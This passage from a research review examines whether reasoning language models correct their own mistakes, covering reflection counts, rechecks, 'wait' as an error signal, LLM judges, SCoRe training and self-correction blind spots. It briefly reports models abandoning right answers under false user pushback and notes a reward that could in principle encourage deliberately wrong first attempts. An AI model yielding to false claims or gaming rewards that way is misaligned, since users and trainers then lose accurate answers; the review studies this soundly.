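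They fine-tuned two chat models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each set. With traces from Qwen3-8B, models trained on the most reflective set scored an average of 4.05 points higher than those trained on the least reflective one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and reflection after the first answer for 0.3. The models trained on the most reflective set wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per trace, but the extra reflection fixed very little.

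Kang and colleagues suggest that reflections show a model several ways of solving the same problem, and that this helps it solve new ones. That is plausible but untested. A greater variety of questions can't be the reason, because the most reflective set had only about half as many questions as the least reflective one.

They also tried to teach correction directly. For about 6,000 problems, they had one Qwen3-8B trace that corrected a wrong answer and another that only confirmed a right one. They built five training sets in which the share of corrective traces ran from none to all. After a trained model gave a wrong candidate answer, its next candidate was right between 3.6% and 5.9% of the time, and this rate didn't rise with the share of corrective traces.

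These experiments used fine-tuning. The study also compares two models before and after reinforcement learning, which improved their first answers but hardly improved their ability to correct wrong ones. The accuracy of the first answer rose by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter one, while the contribution of later reflections rose by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

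This comparison, like all of the study's counts, covers only checks made after a first candidate answer. Suppose a model writes 3x − 4 = 2x + 1, notices before solving that the 3 must also multiply the 4, and goes on to get 13. The method records a right first answer and no correction. Some of the improvement in first answers could therefore come from better checking before the first answer is reached.

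### Checks on the way to an answer

*Self-Verification Dilemma* covers the part of the trace that Kang and colleagues left out of their counts. It used OpenAI's GPT-5 to label the steps in traces from four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Reflective steps often made up at least a third of a trace. GPT-5 then divided them into "rethinks", which change the plan, and "rechecks", which test a result already stated in the trace. In Qwen3-8B's traces, about 40–58% of reflective steps were rechecks.

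Again, most rechecks changed nothing, with around 85–95% confirming the earlier result. The share that corrected an error could still be several times as high as the share Kang and colleagues found after a completed answer, as one would expect if models catch many of their errors before reaching an answer.

The exact share is uncertain, though. In a later part of the same study, GPT-5 labeled about 30% of 10,000 rechecks on older competition problems as necessary, meaning that they found an error or corrected a result. The paper doesn't explain why this is so much higher than 5–15%. Part of the gap may be because the problems were different and the researchers discarded cases that GPT-5 couldn't classify. Until people have labeled a large sample, it is safer to say that rechecks are "usually confirmatory" than to give a percentage.

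### Changes of direction in failing traces

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) makes a more damaging claim, that reconsideration is associated with worse answers. The paper studies "reasoning shifts", in which a trace contains a cue such as "wait" or "actually" and then materially revises the earlier reasoning, for example by switching methods or rejecting a candidate answer. This definition excludes checks that confirm a result and corrections made without a cue.

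Researchers trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. GPT-4o labeled more than a million traces from different stages of training, and only 6.31% contained a shift in reasoning. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.57% of traces with a shift were right, compared with 16.44% of those without one. The researchers conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable inference and that models don't correct themselves this way.

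The gap between 2.57% and 16.44% mostly reflects the mix of tasks. About five in six of the shifted traces came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved, with or without a shift. The results are more varied when the tasks are separated.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
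| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

Shifted traces did better than unshifted ones in crosswords, but the advantage was no longer statistically reliable after controlling for clue and sampling temperature. In mathematics, shifted traces did much worse in all three models.

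Even there, the shifts may not have done any harm. A model has more reason to change direction when its work is already going wrong. Suppose traces that are going wrong would reach a right answer 10% of the time if the model carried on, and changing direction raises that to 25%. If the other traces contain no shifts and are right 70% of the time, comparing the two groups will make the shifts look harmful even though they helped.

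Some of the study's results fit this explanation. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces on the same problem, the gap for Qwen2.5-1.5B in mathematics fell from about 18 points to 8, so hard problems accounted for much of it. The remaining 8 points may reflect differences between attempts at the same problem. The raw gap was also 7 points among the fifth of traces in which the model was least certain about its next tokens, compared with 23 points among the rest. Measuring the effect of a shift would require stopping a trace just before it and continuing from there many times, with and without the shift.

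The models also weren't a strong test of what RLVR can teach. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 31% to 35%, Qwen2.5-7B from 61.6% to 66.4%, and Llama from 40.2% to 48.4%. Training that improved mathematics so little may not have improved checking much either. Not all the shifts were spontaneous, since the crossword prompt told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever one of its checks failed.

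To see whether a stronger model behaved differently, the researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500. It answered correctly in 54% of traces without a shift and 20% of traces with one. Something was wrong with that setup, because DeepSeek reports 97.3% for R1 on the same benchmark. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, even a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's traces reaches 90.6%.

A length limit is the most likely cause. The study's mathematics prompt caps output at 750 tokens, while Qwen3-8B typically uses around 5,000 on these problems. If R1 worked under the same cap, a trace that changed direction would often have run out of tokens before reaching an answer. The paper also gives two conflicting rates for R1's shifts, at most 0.25% in the main text and about 5% in the tables. Its R1 results are therefore poor evidence of how R1 normally reasons.

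The study supports the narrower finding that small models with brief training seldom changed direction, and usually still failed when they did. Prompting Qwen2.5-1.5B to reconsider raised its accuracy in mathematics in the same study, so the finding doesn't show that reconsidering is useless.

### "Wait" as an error alarm

Planting errors is one way to avoid the problem of failing traces. Kou and colleagues took a run of correct steps from a solution and made a copy with a single arithmetic error. They had the model continue both versions and recorded whether a revision marker appeared in the next two sentences. Because the versions differ only in the error, any consistent difference in how often markers appear must come from the error.

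The results are easiest to read in the terms of signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people notice faint signals. The hit rate H is the share of erroneous versions after which the marker appears. The false-alarm rate F is the share of correct versions after which it appears anyway. Two numbers summarize them:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

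The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The sensitivity, d′, is 0 if the marker is equally common after right and wrong steps, and grows as the marker separates them better. The criterion, c, is high if the marker appears rarely and low or negative if it appears often.

In OLMo-3's 7-billion-parameter zero-RL run, the results for the word "wait" alone were as follows.

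| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| d′ | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Criterion c | 0.46 | 0.01 |

For the first column, z(0.471) is −0.073 and z(0.199) is −0.845. Their difference is 0.77, and the negative of their average is 0.46.

The model became better at distinguishing wrong steps from right ones, and it also became more likely to write "wait" after either kind. Kou and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that as training made revision markers more common, the markers would lose their connection with errors. Instead, the connection grew stronger, which is fairly good evidence that this run taught the model something about errors as well as to write "wait" more often.

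How often a "wait" marks a real error also depends on how common errors are. Suppose one step in ten is wrong, so that 1,000 steps contain 100 errors. Before training, "wait" follows 47 of the errors and 179 of the 900 correct steps, so about 21% of "waits" (47 of 226) mark a real error. After training, it follows 74 errors and 229 correct steps, which makes 24%. The share rises only slightly because the model raises 50 more false alarms per 1,000 steps while catching 27 more errors.

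After training, the absence of a "wait" is a better sign that a step is correct. Under the same assumption, 6.8% of the steps not followed by "wait" are wrong before training, and 3.8% are wrong afterwards. Someone reading the trained model's output would learn more from the absence of "wait" than from its presence.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce this improvement. For revision markers of any kind, d′ rose from 0.57 to 1.09 in the zero-RL run. Reinforcement learning changed d′ much less in two OLMo models already fine-tuned on traces, where it rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter model and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32-billion-parameter one. The zero-RL run ended only slightly above where the fine-tuned models began.

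Planted errors may also be easier to catch than a model's own. An inserted arithmetic slip doesn't fit the text around it, whereas a model that has misunderstood a problem may repeat the misunderstanding when it checks its work. And a marker within two sentences shows only that the model paused, since the test doesn't record whether it fixed the error.

### Who decides what counts as a repair

Finding out what follows a "wait" requires reading the text, and researchers usually use another language model for this. As the previous section mentioned, one such judge's labels showed revisions becoming rarer during OLMo-3's zero-RL training, while a human panel's labels showed them becoming more common. This is worrying because the judge looked acceptable by the usual standard. Its agreement with the panel was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But its errors were uneven,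 and it counted far too many revisions in the base model's text, which was enough to reverse the trend.

The panel's own estimate is rough as well: the 95% interval for the share of revisions late in training runs from 4.4% to 36.0%.

The same difficulty undermined an experiment on false alarms. Kou and colleagues inserted "Wait," after correct steps to see whether the word alone would make a model revise them. By the judge's labels, revisions at the end of OLMo-3's zero-RL training were 15.3 points more common after "Wait," than after the neutral word "Next,", compared with 6.7 points for the base model. But when people labeled 40 of the continuations, the judge had caught only about 27% of the revisions they saw. An alternative measure, which automatically looked for changed values, failed its own accuracy check. The researchers call the experiment inconclusive, so it remains unclear how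 often a false alarm leads a model to replace correct work with errors.

The other studies rely on language models' judgments to different degrees. Kang and colleagues used a language model only to locate candidate answers, and a rule-based program decided which were right, so their main result is the least exposed to a language model's errors. *Self-Verification Dilemma* uses GPT-5 to judge whether a recheck found a mistake. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro use GPT-4o to identify changes of direction. Its labels agreed well with those of a human majority (kappa of 0.79), but they compared only 20 traces.

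### Taking the checks away

Researchers can test the value of checks without labeling repairs by suppressing the checks, most simply by banning the words that signal them. Yu and colleagues' ban on reflection markers, described earlier, had mixed effects on accuracy. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (Chenlong Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar ban on 17 words, which slightly harmed models trained with reinforcement learning, according to Kou and colleagues' summary. A model can still check its work in other words under either ban, so these results reflect the effect of removing the vocabulary more than the effect of removing the checks.

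*Self-Verification Dilemma* describes a way to interrupt rechecks. When a small classifier detects a sentence that begins a recheck, the program inserts a sentence into the trace stating that the result needs no further checking and that the model will go on to the next step. The model then continues as if it had written the inserted sentence.

The researchers tested two ways of suppressing rechecks. One suppressed every recheck that the classifier detected. The other suppressed a recheck only if more than 80% of the 30 most similar cases among the 10,000 labeled rechecks had been unnecessary. The accuracies are averages over five sets of competition problems.

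| Model | No suppression | All rechecks suppressed | Selective suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.95% | 79.56% | 81.43% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.66% | 64.21% | 65.78% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.91% | 81.21% | 83.48% |

Suppressing all rechecks shortened the traces by 11–13% and lowered scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points, so the rechecks had helped somewhat. Selective suppression cut tokens by 8–9% with little or no drop in scores. Two of the models gained about half a point, which may be chance. Still, it seems that many useless rechecks can be predicted from the kind of calculation they examine, and that a minority of rechecks provide most of the benefit.

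The full-suppression results probably understate what the checks contribute, because some checks still happened. When the inserted sentence was the weaker "No need to check", a model could respond "Wait, but let me check" and start checking again. The stronger wording worked more often, but some traces still got stuck in a loop where checks were interrupted and restarted. The researchers broke these loops by switching off the detector for three steps after each intervention.

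It is harder to predict from the question alone whether checking will help. Kang and colleagues trained a second classifier that read only the problem and decided whether Qwen3-8B should stop at its first candidate answer or its third. Accuracy rose from 80.9% to 81.8%, which recovered less than a quarter of the accuracy lost by stopping early.

### What a confirmation is worth

Counting only changed answers leaves out any value in checks that confirm an answer. Nobody can know in advance which checks will find an error, and a confirmation can be evidence that the answer is correct. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the check would have failed if the answer had been wrong.

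A check that ends "Yes, that's correct" can be strong or weak evidence that an answer is right, depending on how many wrong answers the check rejects. Suppose 80% of a model's first answers are right, and its check accepts every right answer and rejects 70% of wrong ones. Of 100 answers, the 80 right ones pass along with 6 of the 20 wrong ones, so 93% of the answers that pass are right. If the check rejects only 10% of wrong answers, 18 wrong ones pass, and 82% of the answers that pass are right, barely more than the 80% without a check.

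By this measure, substituting x = 5 into the original equation is a strong check. Expanding the bracket again is a weak one because it may repeat the same mistake. For the same reason, a third or fourth confirmation by the same method adds little, but confirmation by a different method can add a lot.

The studies don't measure this rejection rate directly. In Kang and colleagues' fine-tuned models, a correct answer followed a wrong one only about one time in twenty, which suggests weak checks. But a model may reject a wrong answer and then fail to find the correct one, so the rejection rate could be higher.

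Better evidence helps only if the model also uses it. A confirmed intermediate result is safer to build on, and a failed check is a reason to keep working. But a confirmation at the very end of a trace doesn't change anything the verifier scores.

*First Try Matters* and *Self-Verification Dilemma* both report that models reflected most on MATH-500, the easier set, and less on AIME, where first answers are less reliable. Both papers take this as a sign that checking is poorly matched to need. The token counts for Qwen3-8B make the mismatch look less serious. After its first answer, the model used about 95,000 tokens per additional right answer on MATH-500 and about 92,000 on AIME 2025. The easy problems had fewer errors left to find, but the model fixed a larger share of them, and with shorter traces.

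## Can models correct their reasoning without outside feedback?

In 2023, models usually could not correct their reasoning without outside feedback. When researchers asked them to review their solutions to reasoning problems, they changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Some later models do improve their answers by reviewing them, either because developers trained them to do so or because they are strong enough to find flaws in their own proofs. The size of the gain depends heavily on how often the first answer was already right.

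This section covers checks that someone requests or triggers by adding a word such as "wait", whereas the previous section covered checks that models begin unprompted. The evidence comes from both large commercial models and small open ones, but the newest of these date from 2025.

### The experiments of 2023

Huang and colleagues used three prompts. They asked the model a question, then asked it to review its answer and write feedback, and finally asked it to answer again using that feedback. The model could go through two rounds of review, and no prompt revealed whether its answer was right. In one version of the second prompt, they told the model to assume that the answer could be either correct or incorrect and to "report any serious problems you find".

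The table shows accuracy on GSM8K's word problems and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model | GSM8K, first answer | GSM8K, after two rounds | CommonSenseQA, first answer | CommonSenseQA, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 62.0% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 36.5% |

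Every model got worse on both tests, though some of the drops were tiny. Only GPT-3.5 answered the full test sets. The others answered 200 questions from each, so GPT-4-Turbo got just three fewer questions right on one test and two fewer on the other. With a milder prompt that asked it to verify its answer and explain, it got one fewer right on each test. For GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model, the result is closer to no benefit than to harm.

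GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA probably collapsed in large part because of the prompt. The wrong options in that test are often loosely relevant to the question, so asking a model to find problems with its answer can push it toward one of those options.

The large gains in earlier studies depended on using the answer key to decide when to stop. When Huang and colleagues used the key this way with GPT-3.5, its accuracy rose to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Replacing wrong answers with random guesses would have done almost as well on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options, so allowing up to two different guesses from the other four would correct half of the wrong answers on average and raise accuracy to 87.9%.

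An earlier study also made self-correction look better than it was, because its feedback prompt explained the task better than its original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues reran the study's prompts on a constrained writing task, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they gave clear instructions from the start, the first answer scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

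The other flaw was the number of model calls. A review uses several, and the same calls could instead produce independent answers for a majority vote. Huang and colleagues compared voting with a related method in which copies of a model debate each other's answers. With nine responses per question, debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K and a simple vote reached 88.2%.

### Finding an error and fixing it

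A failed correction can mean that the model didn't notice the error or that it couldn't repair it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) measured the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 reasoning traces from Google's PaLM 2 on five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically and keeping track of shuffled objects. Each trace had a label marking its first mistake, if any. People labeled the traces for four of the tasks and agreed with each other almost perfectly.

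Five models then tried to find the first mistake. GPT-4 did best, giving the right location or correctly reporting no mistake in 52.9% of cases. GPT-3.5-Turbo never exceeded 15%. Reasoning at length about each step didn't reliably help. GPT-4 scored 90.7% this way on the shuffled objects but only 10.3% on logical deduction, where it had scored 67.7% by giving a one-word verdict on each step. Models also reported mistakes in flawless traces more often when they made more judgments per trace.

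Models were much better at repairing mistakes than at finding them. When Tyen and colleagues gave a model the location of the mistake and had it resume from there, performance improved on all five tasks, with little harm to answers that were already right. The test made correction easier, because the model also learned from the location that a mistake existed. The result still suggests that detection was the main obstacle in 2023. Detection could also be trained, since a small classifier trained on other tasks located mistakes better than a prompted large model.

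### When a review pays off

Three numbers determine whether a review raises accuracy. Let p be the accuracy of the first answers, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

$$\text{new accuracy} = p + (1-p)f - pb$$

The middle term is what the review gains from the wrong answers, and the last is what it loses from the right ones. Accuracy rises only if the gain is larger, which means

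$$\frac{f}{b} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, then reviews its answers, fixing 30% of the wrong ones and spoiling 10% of the right ones. It fixes 6 answers and spoils 8, leaving 78 right. Accuracy falls even though the model is three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

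For review to raise accuracy, the share of wrong answers it fixes (f) must exceed the share of right answers it spoils (b) by a factor that grows steeply with the model's initial accuracy (p). At p = 0.5, f only has to exceed b. At p = 0.9 it must exceed 9b, and at p = 0.95 it must exceed 19b. Even a review that fixed every error would lower accuracy at p = 0.95 if it spoiled more than about 5.3% of the right answers.

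On 200 GSM8K questions, GPT-4 got 191 right at first but only 183 after one round of reviewing its own answers. It had only nine wrong answers to fix, and it must have changed at least eight right answers to wrong ones.

The same arithmetic explains a result in *Are You Sure?* by Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023). They gave ten models classification tasks and then challenged each answer with a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" Every model changed its wrong answers more readily than its right ones, so the models could partly distinguish between them, but every model still lost accuracy. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, a ratio of about 3 to 1. Because 88.4% of its first answers were right, it needed a ratio of at least 7.6 to 1 to avoid losing accuracy. Its accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

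Part of that loss came from deference to the user. The models' scores fell by an average of 7.2 points when the user asked "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and by 22.8 when the user claimed that a teacher had called the answer wrong. Claims like the one about the teacher are false outside feedback, so the experiment measures more than a model's ability to check itself.

### Forcing a model to reconsider

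Besides raising doubts about spontaneous changes of direction (see the previous section), d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested forced ones. After a model answered, they queried it again with the same settings and added the cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." For Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Across 320,000 pairs of responses, the second pass fixed 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong.

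About 217,000 of the first answers were wrong and 103,000 were right, so f and b were both about 23%. The second pass was about as likely to ruin a right answer as to fix a wrong one. It fixed more answers than it ruined, and so raised accuracy, because about twice as many were wrong as right to begin with. At the same rates, a model that started at 80% accuracy would fall to about 66%.

The table gives f and b for all the cases with usable counts, calculated from the published totals.

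| Model and task | First accuracy | Wrong answers fixed (f) | Right answers spoiled (b) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.2% | 23.3% | 22.8% | +8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7% | 7.2% | 62.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 55.1% | 33.9% | 16.8% | +6.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 44.2% | 21.8% | 37.1% | −4.2 |

Low initial accuracy only partly explains which models improve. Qwen2.5-7B got more than half of its first answers right and still improved, because it fixed wrong answers at twice the rate it spoiled right ones. Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size, started lower and got worse when given the same sentence.

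If a model answers a question twice in the same way, with nothing learned in between, chance will turn some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, in equal numbers on average. In crosswords the numbers were nearly equal, with 5,380 answers changing from wrong to right and 5,004 from right to wrong, so the cue did little more there than a second try would have. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B's second pass was better than its first. Running a second pass without the cue would show how much of that improvement came from the cue's wording.

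The cue helped most when the model had been uncertain. In a smaller experiment with three other wordings of the cue, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured uncertainty by how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. An increase of one standard deviation in uncertainty multiplied the odds of a right answer after the cue by 2.2 to 2.5, after they controlled for whether the first answer had been right.

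This suggests reviewing only the doubtful answers. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on four-fifths of its questions and 30% accurate on the rest, and that a review corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 20% of right ones (f = b = 0.2). Reviewing everything would lower overall accuracy from 82% to about 69%, while reviewing only the less accurate fifth would raise it to 83.6%. Because the review is equally unreliable in both cases, the difference comes entirely from the model's ability to identify which answers are doubtful.

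### Training a model to correct itself

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, reported one of the first clear gains from self-correction without outside feedback. Their method, SCoRe, rewards a model over two attempts at a problem. Between attempts, the model receives a fixed instruction that there might be an error and that it should correct it "if any". The rewards come from an answer key during training, but the model gets no outside feedback when tested.

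The results below are for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH problems. The paper gives fixed and spoiled answers as shares of all problems, and the table converts those shares to f and b.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | f | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right solutions | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
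| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 61.8% | 59.4% | not given | not given |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

After SCoRe training, revising its answers raised the model's accuracy by 4.4 points, instead of lowering it by 11.2. Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of all problems where this happened fell by 14.4 points, while the share where the model corrected a wrong answer rose by only 1.2. The trained model still failed to correct about 85% of its wrong answers.

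The training method in the third row is the closest to ordinary RLVR because it rewards only the correctness of a single answer. It made first answers much better and revision less harmful, but revising still lowered the score by 2.4 points. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, at least, rewarding right answers didn't produce useful correction on request. Newer models that write long reasoning traces may learn more about correction from the same reward.

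Rewarding both attempts isn't enough either. A model can maximize the reward on its training problems by improving its first answer and then repeating that answer. This happened when Kumar and colleagues tried plain two-attempt training. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them didn't grow.

SCoRe works against this in two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt, with a strong penalty if the model's first attempts drift from those of the original model. The model therefore can't succeed just by answering better the first time. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second one:

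$$\text{bonus} = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. If α is 2, correcting a wrong answer earns a bonus of 2, and changing a right answer to a wrong one brings a penalty of 2. There is no bonus or penalty if both attempts are right or both are wrong. The total reward over both attempts is therefore 3 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, but only 2 for two right answers. In principle, this could reward a model for getting the first attempt wrong on purpose, but first-attempt accuracy rose during training, so there is no sign that Gemini learned to do this.

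Practice on the model's own mistakes was important. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on a fixed collection of first attempts, it became better at correcting those attempts but worse at correcting its own. Fine-tuning another Gemini model on paired solutions also raised its success at repairing programs written by PaLM 2, from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost as high as the 60.6% achieved with SCoRe. But when the fine-tuned model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points, while the accuracy of the model trained with SCoRe rose by 12.2.

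SCoRe also outperformed majority voting when both used the same number of solutions, which debate had failed to do. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent attempts added 7.4 points, while generating 16 attempts and revising each one once added 10.5.

### The same error in two places

Models may fail to correct an error partly because it appears in their own output. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by planting identical errors in two places. In one condition, the user's message asks for 1 + 1 and then states that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and "The answer is 3" appears as the beginning of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. A model that corrects the user but not itself evidently has the knowledge to fix the error. Tsui calls the gap a blind spot:

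$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

A value of 1 means that the model never recovers from an error in its own reply, and 0 means that it recovers equally often wherever the error appears. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The errors ranged from mistakes in simple sums to flawed solutions to competition problems.

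Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Muennighoff and colleagues had already used the word that year to make fine-tuned models reason for longer, but here it worked on models without that fine-tuning. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own replies. Adding "Wait" raised that to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% with reasoning on.

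Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. On GSM8K problems, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had a blind spot of 68.9%. A version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces had a blind spot of −3.1%, so it did slightly better with errors in its own replies. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In several common datasets for tuning chat models, the typical example contains no words like "wait" or "hold on", whereas the typical example in one large set of reasoning traces contains 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 traces cut its blind spot by 76%. The improvement appeared on mathematical problems, although over 98% of those traces weren't about mathematics.

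This fits the earlier evidence that models learn much of their checking habit from text. It also helps explain what has changed since 2023. Huang and colleagues tested chat models, whose tuning examples probably contained few corrections. Developers of reasoning models have since trained them on many traces in which a mistake is made and then corrected.

Every reply in the blind spot test contained an error, so the figures don't show that adding "Wait" would help in ordinary use, where some answers are already right. In the formula, p was 0, and a model that rejected everything it had written would have done well. In the forced-reconsideration results, a similar cue made Llama 3.1-8B change 37% of its right answers to wrong ones.

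Planted errors also exaggerate how much knowledge models have but fail to use. Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or they may have had it and failed to apply it.

It is still unclear why the location matters. Tsui found that the internal activations of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, differed consistently between the two conditions. Shifting the activations toward the "user's message" state made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies. The word "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction, so it seems to work by a different mechanism. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that earlier methods of improving self-correction don't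 explain why generating a token would make a model less able to detect that the token is wrong.

### Verify and refine at the Mathematical Olympiad

The strongest results for unaided correction come from proofs. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had models attempt the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by repeatedly reviewing their own solutions.

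1. The model writes a proof, under instructions that value rigor over reaching an answer.
2. It reviews the proof and tries to improve it.
3. With a different prompt, the same model acts as a grader. It goes through the proof step by step and lists critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a claim may be true but needs more support.
4. Optionally, the model reviews that list and removes complaints that are mistaken.
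5. It revises the proof to address what remains, and the process returns to step 3.

The program accepts a proof only if it passes the grading step five times, and rejects it if serious problems persist. The model has no web search, code or other tools.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems with this pipeline. In an independent evaluation by MathArena, a group that tests models on new competitions, the same models had scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% by writing 32 solutions per problem and picking their own best one. MathArena later ran the pipeline on a university competition, where it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 57.7% to 94.5%.

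These problems suit self-review far better than GSM8K did. First drafts were mostly poor, so revision could fix a lot with little risk of making them worse. Repeated grading also guards against accepting a bad proof. If one review misses a given error 20% of the time and the reviews are independent, all five will miss it about 0.03% of the time. But reviews by the same model aren't independent, since it may misread the same step every time. A false alarm does less harm than a missed error, as it usually only adds another round of revision.

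The comparison doesn't isolate the value of checking, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro could spend at most 32,768 tokens thinking per request, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. Step 2 gave it up to 32,768 more, and Huang and Yang saw clear improvement before any grading. They also ran the whole process several times per problem. A fair test would give the same number of tokens to a version without the grader. They didn't measure how often the grader was right, but they report from experience that it seldom missed critical errors and sometimes objected to steps that were fine.

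Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that models can't judge their own reasoning. The baseline models also chose among their own solutions, and their 32 attempts gave them many chances to find a valid proof by luck. The cycle of criticism and revision, or the extra thinking it allowed, produced valid proofs that those attempts had not.

Systems with a proof checker receive reliable outside feedback. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, part of the system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad, writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step and reject invalid ones. Its success shows that a model can use a verifier, but is little evidence that a model can correct its reasoning without one.

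### Tasks with many possible answers

Mathematics suits self-review because each step is either valid or not. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, tested eight models on a task with clear rules but endless possible answers. The models had to supply new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made up of trick questions. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents but costs 5. A valid question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it couldn't copy or closely imitate an existing item.

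Three language models graded the questions. When a question failed, the model that had written it wrote an explanation or advice for itself and tried again. The pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, but this gain relied on outside feedback, because the models revised only the questions that the graders had rejected. This also meant that they had no chance to spoil a valid question.

The success rate of retries is a better measure. When the models invented questions from scratch, 17% of first tries and about 13% of retries passed. Reflection gave them no visible advantage over a fresh start, although the retries may have involved harder cases. When they could adapt existing trick questions, 29% of first tries and about 44% of retries passed.

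Of the 567 retries that failed again, 85% broke the same rule as before. About 75% would have done so by chance, because a few kinds of failure were very common. A model that understood its mistake should repeat it less often than chance, but these models repeated it more often. Asking for a replacement without reflection worked about as well as two of the three reflective methods.

Models marketed for their reasoning improved no more than the others. Weatherhead and colleagues report that they improved slightly less, but the group averages behind that finding are inconsistent with the overall improvement. Averaging their results model by model gives a gain of about 22 points for both groups.

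In one example, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini considered a riddle about lily pads that double in area each day. It noted that it mustn't copy from the test, but wrongly concluded that the riddle wasn't in the test and submitted it. On the retry, it reasoned the same way and submitted the riddle again. Models can list the test's original questions when asked, so the knowledge needed to catch the mistake was probably available.

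## What inside the model signals that an answer is wrong?

While a model works on a problem, its internal activations often carry information about whether its current answer is right. Researchers have made models reconsider more or less often by changing some of those activations. But the activations seem to track something closer to the model's confidence than to correctness.

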